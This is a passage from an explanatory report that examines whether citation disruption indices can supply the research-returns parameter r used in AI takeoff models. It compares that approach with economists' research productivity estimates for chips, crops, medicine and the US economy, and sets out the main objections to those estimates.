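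However, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), an earlier study of the same migration, found that industry tends to recruit influential researchers, and that deep learning researchers are much more likely to move there. If companies hire researchers soon after their best papers, those researchers' next papers will usually be less remarkable wherever they work. Companies can also keep their most valuable results secret, in which case the published papers would show falling disruption even if the researchers were making larger advances than before.

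## Whether a disruption trend can be converted into a returns parameter

Suppose the decline in disruption is real, and a database with no errors or missing references would still show average scores falling since 1945. To use that trend in a takeoff model, a modeller would have to convert it into a value of r, which under steady growth is a technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort.

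The modeller would first need a measure of the technology's level in units that keep their meaning from year to year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of the training time needed to match the performance of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by half about every nine months. The disruption index has no such unit, and it can't rise above 1, while efficiency can keep doubling. Adding up the scores doesn't give a level either, because Watson and Crick's paper (0.62) and Monsanto's soybean patent (−0.85) would together lower the total.

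The modeller would also need a measure of effort, because the index covers papers and patents, not the people, money or computing power that went into them. If researchers start splitting the same results across more papers, the number of papers rises even though effort hasn't changed.

Finally, the modeller would need a rule for how much a disruptive paper improves the technology and how much an ordinary one does. The index doesn't provide this rule, and the estimate of r depends almost entirely on it.

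### One disruption series, four values of r

In a hypothetical field, research effort and the number of papers published each year both grow by 5% a year. The field starts with 10,000 papers a year, and 100 papers every year are breakthroughs. Each breakthrough has a disruption score of 0.5, and every other paper scores zero. The average score starts at 0.005 and halves in about 14 years, even though the number of breakthroughs stays constant. Park and colleagues reported that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents also stayed constant in real data.

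Now assume that all of the field's progress comes from its breakthroughs. The table shows what happens to r under four assumptions about the size of each breakthrough.

| What each breakthrough adds | Technology's growth rate | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% of the current level | About 2% a year | About 0.4 |
| 0.05% of the current level | About 5% a year | About 1 |
| 0.1% of the current level | About 10% a year | About 2 |
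| A fixed 0.05 units, starting from a level of 100 | 5% at first, 2.5% after 20 years, 1.25% after 60 years | Ratio starts at 1 and drifts towards zero |

The disruption scores are identical in all four cases, but if AI took over the research, progress would slow down in the first case and accelerate in the third. In the fourth case, the field adds five units every year however many researchers it has. In the law of motion, this means λ is 0 and β is 1, so the true r is 0, and the ratio of growth rates gradually approaches 0.

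The constant number of breakthroughs doesn't determine r either, because breakthroughs per unit of effort fall by about 5% a year in every row, including the one where r is 2.

For software, a proportional gain is often the more natural assumption. An algorithm that halves the computation needed for a task doubles efficiency, whatever the level was before. But a modeller would still not know whether a typical breakthrough raises efficiency by 0.02% or 0.1%, or whether the gains shrink as a field matures. Finding out would require measuring the technology directly, and with that measurement and a record of research effort, the modeller could estimate r without the disruption scores.

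### Large gains from consolidating work

The example gives refinements no credit, which is unrealistic, especially for AI. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, the type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most language models have used since, so the switch to Transformers accounts for none of the 700-fold gain after 2019. A hundred successive refinements that each cut training time by a little over 6% would produce that gain. If the people who used each refinement also cited the work it refined, all hundred papers would have negative disruption scores.

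The real gain was probably a mixture, because some new techniques replaced older ones. The rebalancing of model size and training data, which Tadepalli counts among AI's one-off gains, fits the consolidating pattern. Researchers found that training a smaller network on more text produced a better model for the same computing budget. They kept the Transformer, so later authors had good reason to go on citing the Transformer paper alongside the new result.

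The index can also miss a real displacement. Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko's *Citations Are Late* (2026) used the abstracts of 39,116 language-processing papers from 2013 to 2022 to study how Transformers replaced recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Recurrent models' share peaked at 43% in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022, while the Transformer share rose from zero to 47%. Three versions of the disruption index stayed close to zero throughout.

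Individual papers did not stand out either. BERT, Google's 2018 Transformer that became a standard starting point for language software, scores −0.06. A paper by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues, which added the attention mechanism to recurrent networks and so helped lead to the Transformer, scores 0.10. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues couldn't score the Transformer paper itself because OpenAlex splits it across several records.

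They were promoting a rival measure based on the content of abstracts, so they had an interest in the index doing badly. But one would expect this result from the formula. Machine-learning papers usually compare a new method with older ones, so they cite the older ones even when hardly anyone still uses them. Those citations lower the new method's score or pull it towards zero.

People can easily disagree with the index about whether a paper is disruptive. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) used a language model to classify papers from a leading AI conference as disruptive or consolidating. The researchers gave the model four examples to calibrate its answers. BERT was one of the two they labelled disruptive, because it shifted the field towards training a general model first and then adapting it to each task. They also told the model that an excellent paper can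 be consolidating.

The term "state of the art" adds to the confusion. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) uses the index to compare university and company papers, and defines disruption as "making previous state-of-the-art obsolete". In AI, the state of the art usually means the best result on a standard test. A refinement can easily achieve that result while everyone who uses it still cites the method it refined.

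CD5 scores also lag, since a paper from 2017 has no complete score until 2022. At the average rate since 2019, the efficiency of training a GPT-2-level model would double between six and seven times in those five years. Even if the index tracked technical progress perfectly, it would measure the returns to AI research from several generations of models ago.

### Tests against measured progress and company performance

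Researchers could develop the missing rule for converting disruption trends into a returns parameter by comparing disruption scores with measured progress across many technologies. They have made this comparison with another citation measure, which shows that citations can contain information about technical progress.

That measure is network centrality, which reflects how central a technology's patents are in the citation network of all US patents. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) describes tests of several patent-based measures on 30 technologies with records of actual performance over time. Centrality was by far the best predictor of how fast a technology improved. Its correlation with the logarithm of the yearly improvement rate was 0.8, so it accounts for roughly 64% of the variation in that logarithm. A regression then converts centrality into an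 estimated rate for technologies without performance records.

Thirty technologies is a small sample, and a measure that separates fast-improving technologies from slow ones may not detect a change within one technology over time. The measure also estimates only the rate of improvement, while r depends on the growth of research effort too. Two technologies that both improve by 10% a year can have very different returns if research effort grew by 5% a year in one and 20% in the other. Still, a disruption score would have to pass this kind of test before anyone could use it to estimate technical progress.

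The evidence that links disruption scores to outcomes is much weaker, and it doesn't favour disruption. In a master's thesis, Klijn analysed the patents of 415 companies (3,414 observations). Companies had better innovative performance when they held relatively many patents that stabilised existing technology and only a few that destabilised it. Companies whose patents had a wider mix of scores also tended to do better. Investment in disruptive patents was associated with a solid minimum level of financial performance, but not with a significantly higher chance of extreme success.

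A single thesis can't settle the question, and a company's performance is not the same as technical progress, because a company can profit from a modest refinement or lose money on an invention that benefits everyone else. But the result is consistent with Funk and Owen-Smith's original view that inventions which build on their predecessors produce most of the economic benefits.

Comparisons between countries also test whether the index measures technical progress. Rutzer, Filimonovic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries*, calculated average disruption scores for inventions with US patents, published between 1990 and 2015. With the US citation data that most studies use, American inventors scored as less disruptive than those in Japan, South Korea, China and every major European country. This ranking conflicts with a large body of evidence that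 the United States led in technical progress.

Rutzer and colleagues trace much of this ranking to missing citations. The US data leave out citations made at foreign patent offices, and inventors and examiners tend to cite patents from their own country, so foreign inventions lose more of their links to earlier work. When the team added citations from patent offices around the world, the advantage of foreign inventors fell by 64% to 148% of the average US score. American patents then scored higher than those of every major European country, and the Asian lead shrank considerably.

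The corrected ranking is more believable, but it does not provide a rule for converting disruption scores into a returns parameter. The study has no independent measure of how much each country's technology improved. It also shows that the choice of citation data alone can reverse the order of two regions, and an error that large would carry over into any value of r calculated from the scores.

### Whether both could fall for the same reason

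There is a serious argument that the disruption trend matters for r even without a conversion rule. A new fundamental idea may open up a set of improvements, with progress slowing once researchers have worked through them, until the next such idea arrives. If fundamental ideas are running out, new papers would increasingly build on old ones, lowering disruption scores, and each further improvement would take more effort, lowering r.

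Some limits to refinement are easy to see in AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels already run at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, no amount of research can more than double it. Neglected parts of a system can also hold back the whole. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of two necessary steps whose computing costs add up, overall efficiency A is given by

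1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

When the two steps initially require equal resources, nearly eliminating what one step requires only halves the total. Further progress then depends on the other step. The paper uses this model to explain how automated research could produce a "growth spurt" that later stalls. It also suggests that AI agents could plausibly be good at improvements they can measure on benchmarks but less good at major breakthroughs, which would make the supply of fundamental ideas matter even more.

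A slower supply of new paradigms could lower r from above 1, where the feedback loop accelerates, to below 1, where it fades. Suppose that each new paradigm allows refinements that improve a technology fourfold, and that researchers use up all of them before the next paradigm arrives. If a new paradigm arrives every 20 years, the technology doubles every ten years on average, or grows by about 7% a year. With effort growing by 5% a year, r, the ratio of the two growth rates, is about 1.4. If the gap between paradigms then lengthens to 40 years while effort keeps growing at the same rate, average growth falls to about 3.5% a year and r falls to about 0.7.

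A modeller who accepted this account would need to know how often new paradigms arrive and how much room each one leaves. The average disruption score of a paper measures neither. The number of highly disruptive works is more relevant, but it has reportedly stayed constant, which suggests that the gap between paradigms has not lengthened. That count is itself questionable because it may consist largely of records with missing references.

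Other evidence gives the argument some support. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the inventory of 105 studies, lists work by Kedrick and colleagues on 2.6 million papers in physics and the social sciences. The rate at which those fields replaced their core concepts fell by about 16% between 1965 and 2016, and a lower rate was associated with lower disruption. The inventory also lists a study by Fang and Evans, which reports that foundational work within fields has declined in recent years. Lyu analysed 308,000 US patents from 1977 to 2006 and found that the accumulation of knowledge had, on balance, a negative effect on innovation. This result is the closest to the idea that research gets harder as a field advances, but the scores of patents from those years are also the most distorted when a database omits references from before 1976.

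But disruption could also decline for reasons that have little to do with a shortage of ideas. Bräuer (2024) built an economic model calibrated to the worldwide fall in disruptive patents. In that model, companies deliberately hold back inventions that would threaten their existing business, and this accounts for 52% of the decline up to 2010. If Bräuer is right, about half of the missing inventions could have been found, and the trend is weak evidence about β.

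Boot and Vladimirov report that the share of nondisruptive patents rose substantially because of the 1999 law on publishing patent applications. A change in disclosure rules can alter which inventions companies choose to patent without making inventions harder to discover. Other proposed causes, such as the ageing of the research workforce, are specific to humans and may not apply to AI researchers.

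The shared-cause argument is therefore a reason to take low values of r seriously, but it doesn't provide an estimate of r. Its strength depends on what caused the decline, which can't be inferred from the trend alone. Even Wu and colleagues, three of whom wrote the 2023 *Nature* study, describe disruptive and consolidating work as both essential to progress and argue for a balance between them. They don't claim that a lower average disruption score means a particular loss of technical progress.

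### Use in takeoff models and in policy debate

The main takeoff models set r using estimates of how fast software has improved and how fast research effort has grown, not disruption scores. For example, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation could affect the economy, uses a default return to software research of 1.25, taken from Erdil and colleagues' work on fields such as computer vision and computer chess. It sets λ at 0.4 and calculates β as 0.4/1.25, or 0.32.

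| Model or analysis | Basis for r | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Growth in human research input and the resulting software improvement, with adjustments for compute bottlenecks and smarter AI | Median 1.2, range 0.4 to 3.6 |
| *GATE* | Estimates by Erdil and colleagues for several kinds of software | 1.25 |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by growth of research effort | About 1 |
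| Chan and colleagues | Estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three subfields of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 |

These values are not strictly comparable. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, for instance, whether progress can sustain its own acceleration depends on r, on how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and on how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. An r of about 1 therefore doesn't put that model exactly at the threshold.

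The same paper includes a long list of data that its authors would like AI companies to publish, including the computing power used to train recent models, numbers of researchers and engineers, spending on experiments, and the computing power that goes to AI systems doing research. Nothing on the list is based on citations. Both this paper and Chan and colleagues cite the economic study by Bloom and colleagues when they discuss diminishing returns outside AI.

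The disruption index has had more influence on arguments about science policy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of U.S. Science and Technology* describes the past 40 years as a period of relative stagnation, with more scientists and more publications but "less and less to show for it", and supports this with a long quotation from the 2023 *Nature* study. Samuel Hammond of the foundation cites the same study in testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives. He also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper on the intelligence explosion, which does not use the index.

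The foundation's complaint is about research productivity, because it compares science's inputs with its outputs. The *Nature* study measures neither. It does interpret its result as reinforcing concerns about a slowdown, so the foundation has not misrepresented it, but disruption scores can't show that each scientist now contributes less.

The step from disruption to returns is most explicit in a speech by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science office. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the National Academy of Sciences* (2025), he named the invention of Transformers among the "tremendous advances" of recent years. He then said that papers and patents across the sciences had become less disruptive since 1980, and added, "We are seeing diminishing returns."

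The 1980 starting date weakens the evidence, because most of the reported fall for papers came earlier, and Macher and colleagues trace most of the later fall for patents to missing references. Transformers are also an awkward example for the argument, since disruption scores barely changed when they arrived. Kratsios's next example, biomedical research, at least includes a measure of effort in the form of budgets, which have risen sharply since the 1990s.

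## How economists measure ideas getting harder to find

Disruption scores don't measure how much a technology has improved or how much research went into it. Economists who study research productivity start by measuring both. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues did this for the whole US economy, computer chips, crops, medicine and individual companies. In almost every case, research effort had risen a great deal and research productivity had fallen sharply. Their results can be converted into r with little extra work.

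### Dividing growth by research effort

Economists calculate research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by effective research effort. If 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 5% a year, and decades later it takes 4,000 to achieve the same 5%, research productivity has fallen by 75%.

Effective research effort is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. It equals the number of researchers a budget could hire if all of it went on salaries. Clancy's OECD review of this evidence, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Spending quadruples, but the effective number of researchers is 1,000 in both years.

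Effective effort differs from a head count because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials. If half of each budget in the example went on equipment, the industry would employ 500 scientists in both years but spend four times as much on equipment in 2000. Effective effort would still be unchanged. Adjusting the budgets only for consumer prices would make effort appear to quadruple and research productivity appear to fall more steeply.

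The choice of wage series also affects the result. Bloom and his co-authors deflated research spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less able. If so, the wage of an equally able researcher rose faster than the series shows, and research effort grew more slowly than the calculation implies. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) therefore repeated the calculation in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* with two other deflators, one in which wages grow an extra 1% a year and one based on GDP per person.

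### Chips, the US economy, crops, medicine and companies

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is about 35% a year, continuously compounded like all the growth rates here. To measure the research effort behind it, Bloom and colleagues collected data on research spending at more than 35 companies. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, they counted only a share of the spending, based on the proportion of the company's patents that concerned semiconductors.

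Doubling transistor density every two years took more than 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971. An 18-fold rise over 43 years is about 6.7% a year. Density kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity fell about as fast as effort rose. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the fall at 6.8% a year, which halves research productivity every ten years.

For the whole US economy, economists measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital used. They measure effort by national investment in research, software and other intellectual property, divided by the wage of skilled workers. Since the 1930s, effort has risen 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. Research productivity fell faster than effort rose because TFP growth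 slowed to a little over half its earlier rate. Measuring effort by the number of researchers in OECD countries, with or without China and Russia, gives a similar or larger decline.

The crop studies use average American yields per acre of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, which roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in two ways. The narrow measure counts public and private spending on making the plants themselves more productive, and the broad measure adds spending on protecting them from pests and disease. Research productivity fell in seven of the eight resulting series and rose by 1.3% a year in the other, which was cotton with the broad measure.

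In medicine, the number of new drugs that US regulators approve each year has shown little trend since 1970, while spending on drug research has grown enormously. Approvals per effective researcher fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, and were down by a factor of 5 in 2014. For cancer and heart disease, the researchers found that the years of life saved per scientific article or clinical trial also fell over time. These disease studies share a weakness with citation research, because the number of articles can grow when scientists divide the same work into more articles.

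The last group consists of companies listed on US stock exchanges. Growth in sales, stock market value, employment or sales per employee, averaged over a decade, serves as an indirect measure of their technology. The sample leaves out decades in which a company shrank, since research can't have caused the shrinkage. Of 469 companies followed for three decades, only about 12% had rising research productivity as measured by sales. Clancy cites similar results for companies in China and Germany, but warns that a company can become more profitable just by entering a larger market, without improving its technology.

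The table gives the main estimates for some of these cases. The fourth column is β, which measures how strongly improvement gets harder, calculated assuming λ is 1. The last column is r, which is then 1/β.

| Case | Period | Annual change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy (TFP) | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Chips (transistor density) | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | About 5 |
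| Semiconductor industry (TFP) | 1975–2011 | −5.6% | 0.4 | About 2.5 |
| US agriculture (TFP) | 1970–2007 | −3.7% | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Corn yields, narrow effort | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn yields, broad effort | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Wheat yields, narrow effort | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | – | – |
| Companies, by sales | Three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
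| Companies, by employment | Three decades | −14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |

### From research productivity to r

When λ is 1, the law of motion makes research productivity equal to θ · A^(−β). It then falls by β times the growth rate of A, so

β = (annual fall in research productivity) / (annual growth rate of A)

For chips, that is 6.8% divided by 35%, or about 0.2, so r is about 5. Counting doublings gives the same result. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled a little more than four times.

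TFP in the US economy grew by about 1.65% a year, so β is 5.1/1.65, or 3.1, and r is 0.32. Epoch AI also takes 0.32 from the study, but its own replication gave a median of 0.25. Dividing the growth rate of TFP by the growth rate of effort would give 0.38, but that shortcut assumes steady growth, and TFP growth slowed.

Research productivity therefore fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet r is about 16 times higher for chips because chip density grew much faster than TFP. Keeping up the pace in chips took an 18-fold increase in research effort, but density rose by a factor of millions. In the economy as a whole, a 23-fold increase in effort raised TFP a little more than threefold.

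The two cases would behave very differently in a takeoff model. Suppose each technology supplied its own research effort in proportion to its level, as AI software does in the simplest version of the feedback loop. Each doubling would then take about 57% as long as the one before with the exponents for chips, and more than four times as long with those for the US economy. This is not a forecast for the chip industry, because denser chips don't design their successors or build the factories to make them. But someone who saw only the two rates of decline would wrongly expect progress to slow down sooner in chips.

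Research productivity in chips thus fell steeply while r was well above 1, so a steep fall alone doesn't predict that automated research would slow down. But the table gives no general reason for optimism, because r is below 1 in every row except the two for semiconductors, and far below 1 for corn and wheat. The table also doesn't show whether AI software resembles chips or corn.

The distinction also helps with a disagreement about what "harder to find" means. Clancy reports that from 1980 to 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant while corn yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Yields grew from about 100 to 150 bushels per acre over that period, so the same annual gain fell from 1.5% to 1% of the total. By Bloom and colleagues' definition, ideas were getting harder to find. Others disagree, because the same research effort kept adding the same number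 of bushels.

In the law of motion, constant effort producing constant absolute gains means that β is exactly 1. If λ is also 1, then r is 1, the threshold between acceleration and slowdown. The definition that the critics prefer thus happens to be the more relevant one for takeoff models. If the absolute gain from a unit of effort grows as the technology advances, r is above 1, and if it shrinks, r is below 1. For chips, the number of transistors that each effective researcher added to a chip per year grew more than 100,000-fold. (Clancy's corn example treats all agricultural research as one pool. Spending directed at corn itself grew quickly, which is why the r for corn in the table is so much lower than 1.)

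### Why these measurements can yield an r

Transistor density, bushels per acre and total factor productivity (TFP) all have a level that can double, and a doubling means the same thing in 1975 as in 2005. The same is true of effective research effort. Disruption scores provide neither a level of this kind nor a measure of research effort.

For new drugs, Bloom and his co-authors gave no value for β because they measured output as the number of approvals, not as a level of drug technology that could grow by some percentage. They had good data on spending and a reliable count of approvals, so they could still calculate how fast approvals per researcher fell. They also note that counting approvals leaves out how important each drug is. A count of highly disruptive papers likewise leaves out how important each paper is.

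Even when research output has units, r depends on which units a modeller picks. The two semiconductor rows describe much the same research effort, but r is about 5 when the output is transistor density and about 2.5 when it is the industry's TFP. If engineers decided that a chip's real value grew with the square root of its transistor count, each doubling of density would count as half a doubling of value, and r would also halve. For a takeoff model, the right unit is the one in which doubling A doubles the research workforce. Neither transistor density nor national TFP was chosen with that in mind, so a modeller can't average the r of 5 and the r of 0.32 as if they were on the same scale.

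The choice of wage series matters much less. With the two alternative series, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the US economy fell by 4.1% or 4.4% a year instead of 5.1%, which raises r from 0.32 to about 0.4. For chips, the annual fall becomes 5.8% or 5.6%, and r rises to about 6. The two values of r remain far apart, and neither crosses the threshold.

### The assumption about λ

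Dividing growth by effort assumes that λ is 1, meaning that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. Few economists think research is completely free of duplicated work. Because r is λ/β, a lower λ reduces r in proportion if β stays the same. With λ at 0.5, r drops from 5 to 2.5 for chips and from 0.32 to 0.16 for the US economy. For chips, r stays above 1 as long as λ is above 0.2.

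But keeping β fixed is a problem because the values in the table come from attributing the whole fall in research productivity to harder problems. If researchers increasingly duplicated each other's work as their numbers grew, duplication explains part of the fall, and β must be smaller too. The table below compares keeping β fixed with recalculating it from the same historical growth rates.

| λ | Chips: r with β fixed | Chips: r with β recalculated | US economy: r with β fixed | US economy: r with β recalculated |
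|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Recalculating β leaves r unchanged for chips, because under steady growth r depends only on the two growth rates. For the US economy, r falls slightly because duplication can't explain the slowdown in TFP growth. Recalculating is more consistent unless a modeller has separate evidence about β.

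A lower λ still slows the acceleration. With λ at 0.5 and β recalculated at about 0.1, each doubling for a technology with the same r as chips would take 76% as long as the one before, compared with 57% when λ is 1.

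## Objections to the research productivity evidence

Critics mostly accept that research spending has grown much faster than productivity, but they disagree with Bloom and colleagues about why. If the gap comes partly from measurement problems, or from limits that only human researchers have, the published values of r could be a poor guide to automated research.

### Productivity reflects more than ideas

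TFP is a remainder, so it includes anything besides labour and capital that affects output, whether or not it is technology. Estimates can also depend heavily on the data. Erdil and colleagues cite two studies of China. One used official output figures and found that TFP grew by 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004, while the other used higher output figures for 1978 and found growth of around zero. The American figures are much less controversial, but economists still have to decide how to count education, capital and the division of resources among companies.

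That last factor could bias r in either direction. If some TFP growth came from moving workers and capital to better uses, new ideas produced only the rest, and r is lower than the published figure. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2022 model by Charles Jones that separates reallocation from new ideas.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a December 2025 magazine essay, argues for the opposite bias. A country's productivity is an average of its companies' productivity, weighted by market share. Suppose two companies each have half the market. One produces 100 units per worker and the other 200, so the average is 150. Both then improve by 10%. If their shares stay the same, the average also rises by 10%, to 165. But if the better company's share falls to 40%, the average rises by less than 3%, to 154, even though both companies still improved by 10%.

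The essay cites research by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found in US census data that the average company's productivity kept growing at its earlier rate while less productive companies gained market share. In that case, TFP growth understates the growth of ideas, and the estimate of r is too low.

The correction would have to be very large to raise r to the threshold of 1. Research effort in the US economy grew by 4.3% a year and TFP by about 1.65%. If ideas had really grown by 2% a year, dividing the growth rates would give an r of about 0.47. For r to reach 1, ideas would need to have grown by 4.3% a year, more than two and a half times as fast as measured productivity.

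The objection also applies less to the case studies that use physical units. Market shares don't affect the number of transistors on a chip. The objection applies more to crop yields than to transistor counts, because a better seed raises yields only if farmers plant it. Asterisk suggests that farmers may not have heard of new varieties or may consider them too risky.

### Additive growth

The law of motion treats steady progress as growth by the same percentage every year. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) argues that TFP instead grows by roughly the same amount every year. If so, TFP's growth rate must fall as its level rises, and so must research productivity, which has that growth rate in its numerator.

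The table shows a technology that starts at 100 and gains 2 units a year. If the workforce stays at 1,000 researchers, the growth rate in the third column is also research productivity per 1,000 researchers. The last two columns instead assume that the workforce starts at 1,000 and doubles every 50 years.

| Year | Level | Growth rate | Growth rate per 1,000 researchers, growing workforce | Units added per 1,000 researchers, growing workforce |
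|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2% | 2% | 2 |
| 50 | 200 | 1% | 0.5% | 1 |
| 100 | 300 | 0.67% | 0.17% | 0.5 |

With a fixed workforce, the situation is the same as in the corn example. Research productivity measured in percentages falls by two thirds over the century, even though the same number of people add the same 2 units every year. With a growing workforce, it falls whether one counts percentages or units, because four times as many people are adding the same 2 units.

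The US economy resembles the second case. TFP rose a little more than threefold while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, so additive growth can explain a fall of about threefold. The remaining factor of about 12 is a decline in how much TFP each unit of research effort adds. Additive growth doesn't imply a higher r either. If TFP had grown by the same amount each year while effort grew by 4.3% a year, setting λ to 1 and using TFP's average growth rate would give a β of about 3.6 and an r of about 0.28, slightly below the published 0.32.

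The evidence that TFP growth is additive is fairly strong for recent decades. Philippon used British data from 1600 to 1914 and American data from 1890 onwards, and found that US productivity had grown linearly for the past 90 years, according to his university, NYU Stern. The additive model also fitted better than the exponential one in every country with TFP data. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) reach the same conclusion for the US with a Bayesian method, which combines a starting belief with the data. The data favoured the additive model even when they gave it a low starting probability.

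The case for linear growth is weaker over longer periods. Philippon needs several straight lines to fit the distant past, with the slope changing in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. A series of lines, each steeper than the last, can look much like an exponential curve. A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, an online forum thread, summarises a critique which found that exponential models do better on longer trends. By that account, the linear model's advantage in recent data comes mainly from how it treats random errors.

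Linear growth describes AI software progress poorly, whether or not it fits TFP. The efficiency of training a GPT-2-level model rose 700-fold over seven years. If it had risen by the same amount each day, the first doubling would have taken about four days.

### The ability of the average researcher

When a profession expands quickly, it may have to recruit people less suited to it. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Over the same period, the number of researchers rose more than sixfold, and their share of the labour force grew from 0.6% to 1.4%.

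Dividing research spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues did, doesn't correct for a decline in researchers' average ability. A laboratory with $10 million can hire 100 researchers at $100,000 each. If later recruits are half as able and earn half as much, the same budget pays for 200. Dividing the budget by the average wage gives 200 researchers, but they can do only as much work as the original 100. The right divisor is the wage for a fixed amount of ability, which nobody can observe directly.

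Ekerdt and Wu inferred ability from earnings. In a government survey that followed college graduates, people who left research had earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that the people closest to leaving were below average. Earnings among researchers also became more unequal after 1960, as one would expect if the profession had begun admitting people with a wider range of ability. In their model, most of the decline in researchers' average ability comes from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates working in research fell, which slightly raised average ability.

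These estimates depend on pay reflecting research ability, and on a mathematical assumption about how ability is distributed. The survey began in the 1990s, so the model extrapolates back to 1960. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In a supplement to the paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compare two generations of scientists and engineers and find that the younger group had lower and more varied scores on a standard aptitude test, while other workers showed no such change. They also find that inventors whose first patent came in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations for their early patents than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. They acknowledge that this gap could partly reflect how much more new inventors now have to learn.

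A decline in researchers' average ability is different from the duplicated work that λ describes. Duplication depends on the number of researchers, so it continues as long as the workforce grows. Average ability falls only while research takes a growing share of the labour force. Ekerdt and Wu therefore call the decline transitional, and argue that earlier studies mistook it for a permanent feature of research. Correcting the mistake multiplies the long-run growth rate in a standard model by 1.85.

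In that model the long-run growth rate is proportional to r, so r also rises by a factor of 1.85. The corrected r depends on the starting estimate. Ekerdt and Wu count researchers from 1960, when TFP growth was already close to its later rate, and get a β of 1.8 before the correction. This implies an r of about 0.56, which the correction raises to about the threshold of 1.

Bloom and colleagues' series begins in the 1930s and includes a larger slowdown, and the same fall in ability affects it less. When they tested faster wage growth, which allows for a similar fall, r rose only to about 0.4. The correction is clearly important, but whether it brings the US economy near the threshold depends on the period and the measure of effort.

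### More patents, but not more growth

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separately examines how many patents companies get from their research spending and how much companies grow when they get more patents. Its data link US patents to census records on nearly all private employers from 1977 to 2021.

Patents per dollar of research, adjusted for consumer prices, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Among publicly listed companies, which most earlier studies relied on, the ratio ended below where it started. The ratio for breakthrough patents, identified by Kelly and colleagues' text measure, rose steeply and then fell, but also ended above its starting point.

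Fort and colleagues also estimated that doubling a company's research spending was associated with about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more by the mid-2010s. The relationship between patents and growth became stronger too. If a company's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster between 1977 and 1982, and 3.7 points faster between 2012 and 2017. But the growth that patents don't explain declined. One possible reason is that companies now benefit less from each other's ideas.

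Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, report a similar result without using patents to measure output. In US manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, the effect of a company's research on its own productivity rose sharply.

Patent counts are an imperfect measure of ideas, since secrecy and changes in the law also affect how many patents companies seek. Fort and colleagues use statistical models that allow for changes affecting all companies at once, which the simple ratio of patents to dollars does not. They looked for a general decline in patenting that research inputs couldn't explain, and found a significant one in only two of 18 versions of the analysis. But one of those two was the most direct version, which compares patents granted with research spending, and that result is in some tension with their conclusion.

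More fundamentally, a constant number of patents per dollar doesn't contradict Bloom and colleagues. They divide a growth rate by effort, whereas Fort and colleagues divide the number of new ideas by effort. Suppose the same spending produces 1,000 new patents every year. Those patents add 10% to a stock of 10,000 but only 2% to a stock of 50,000, so research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it falls by 80% while patents per dollar stay constant. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their results predict more patents from higher spending but don't guarantee that the stock of patents will grow faster.

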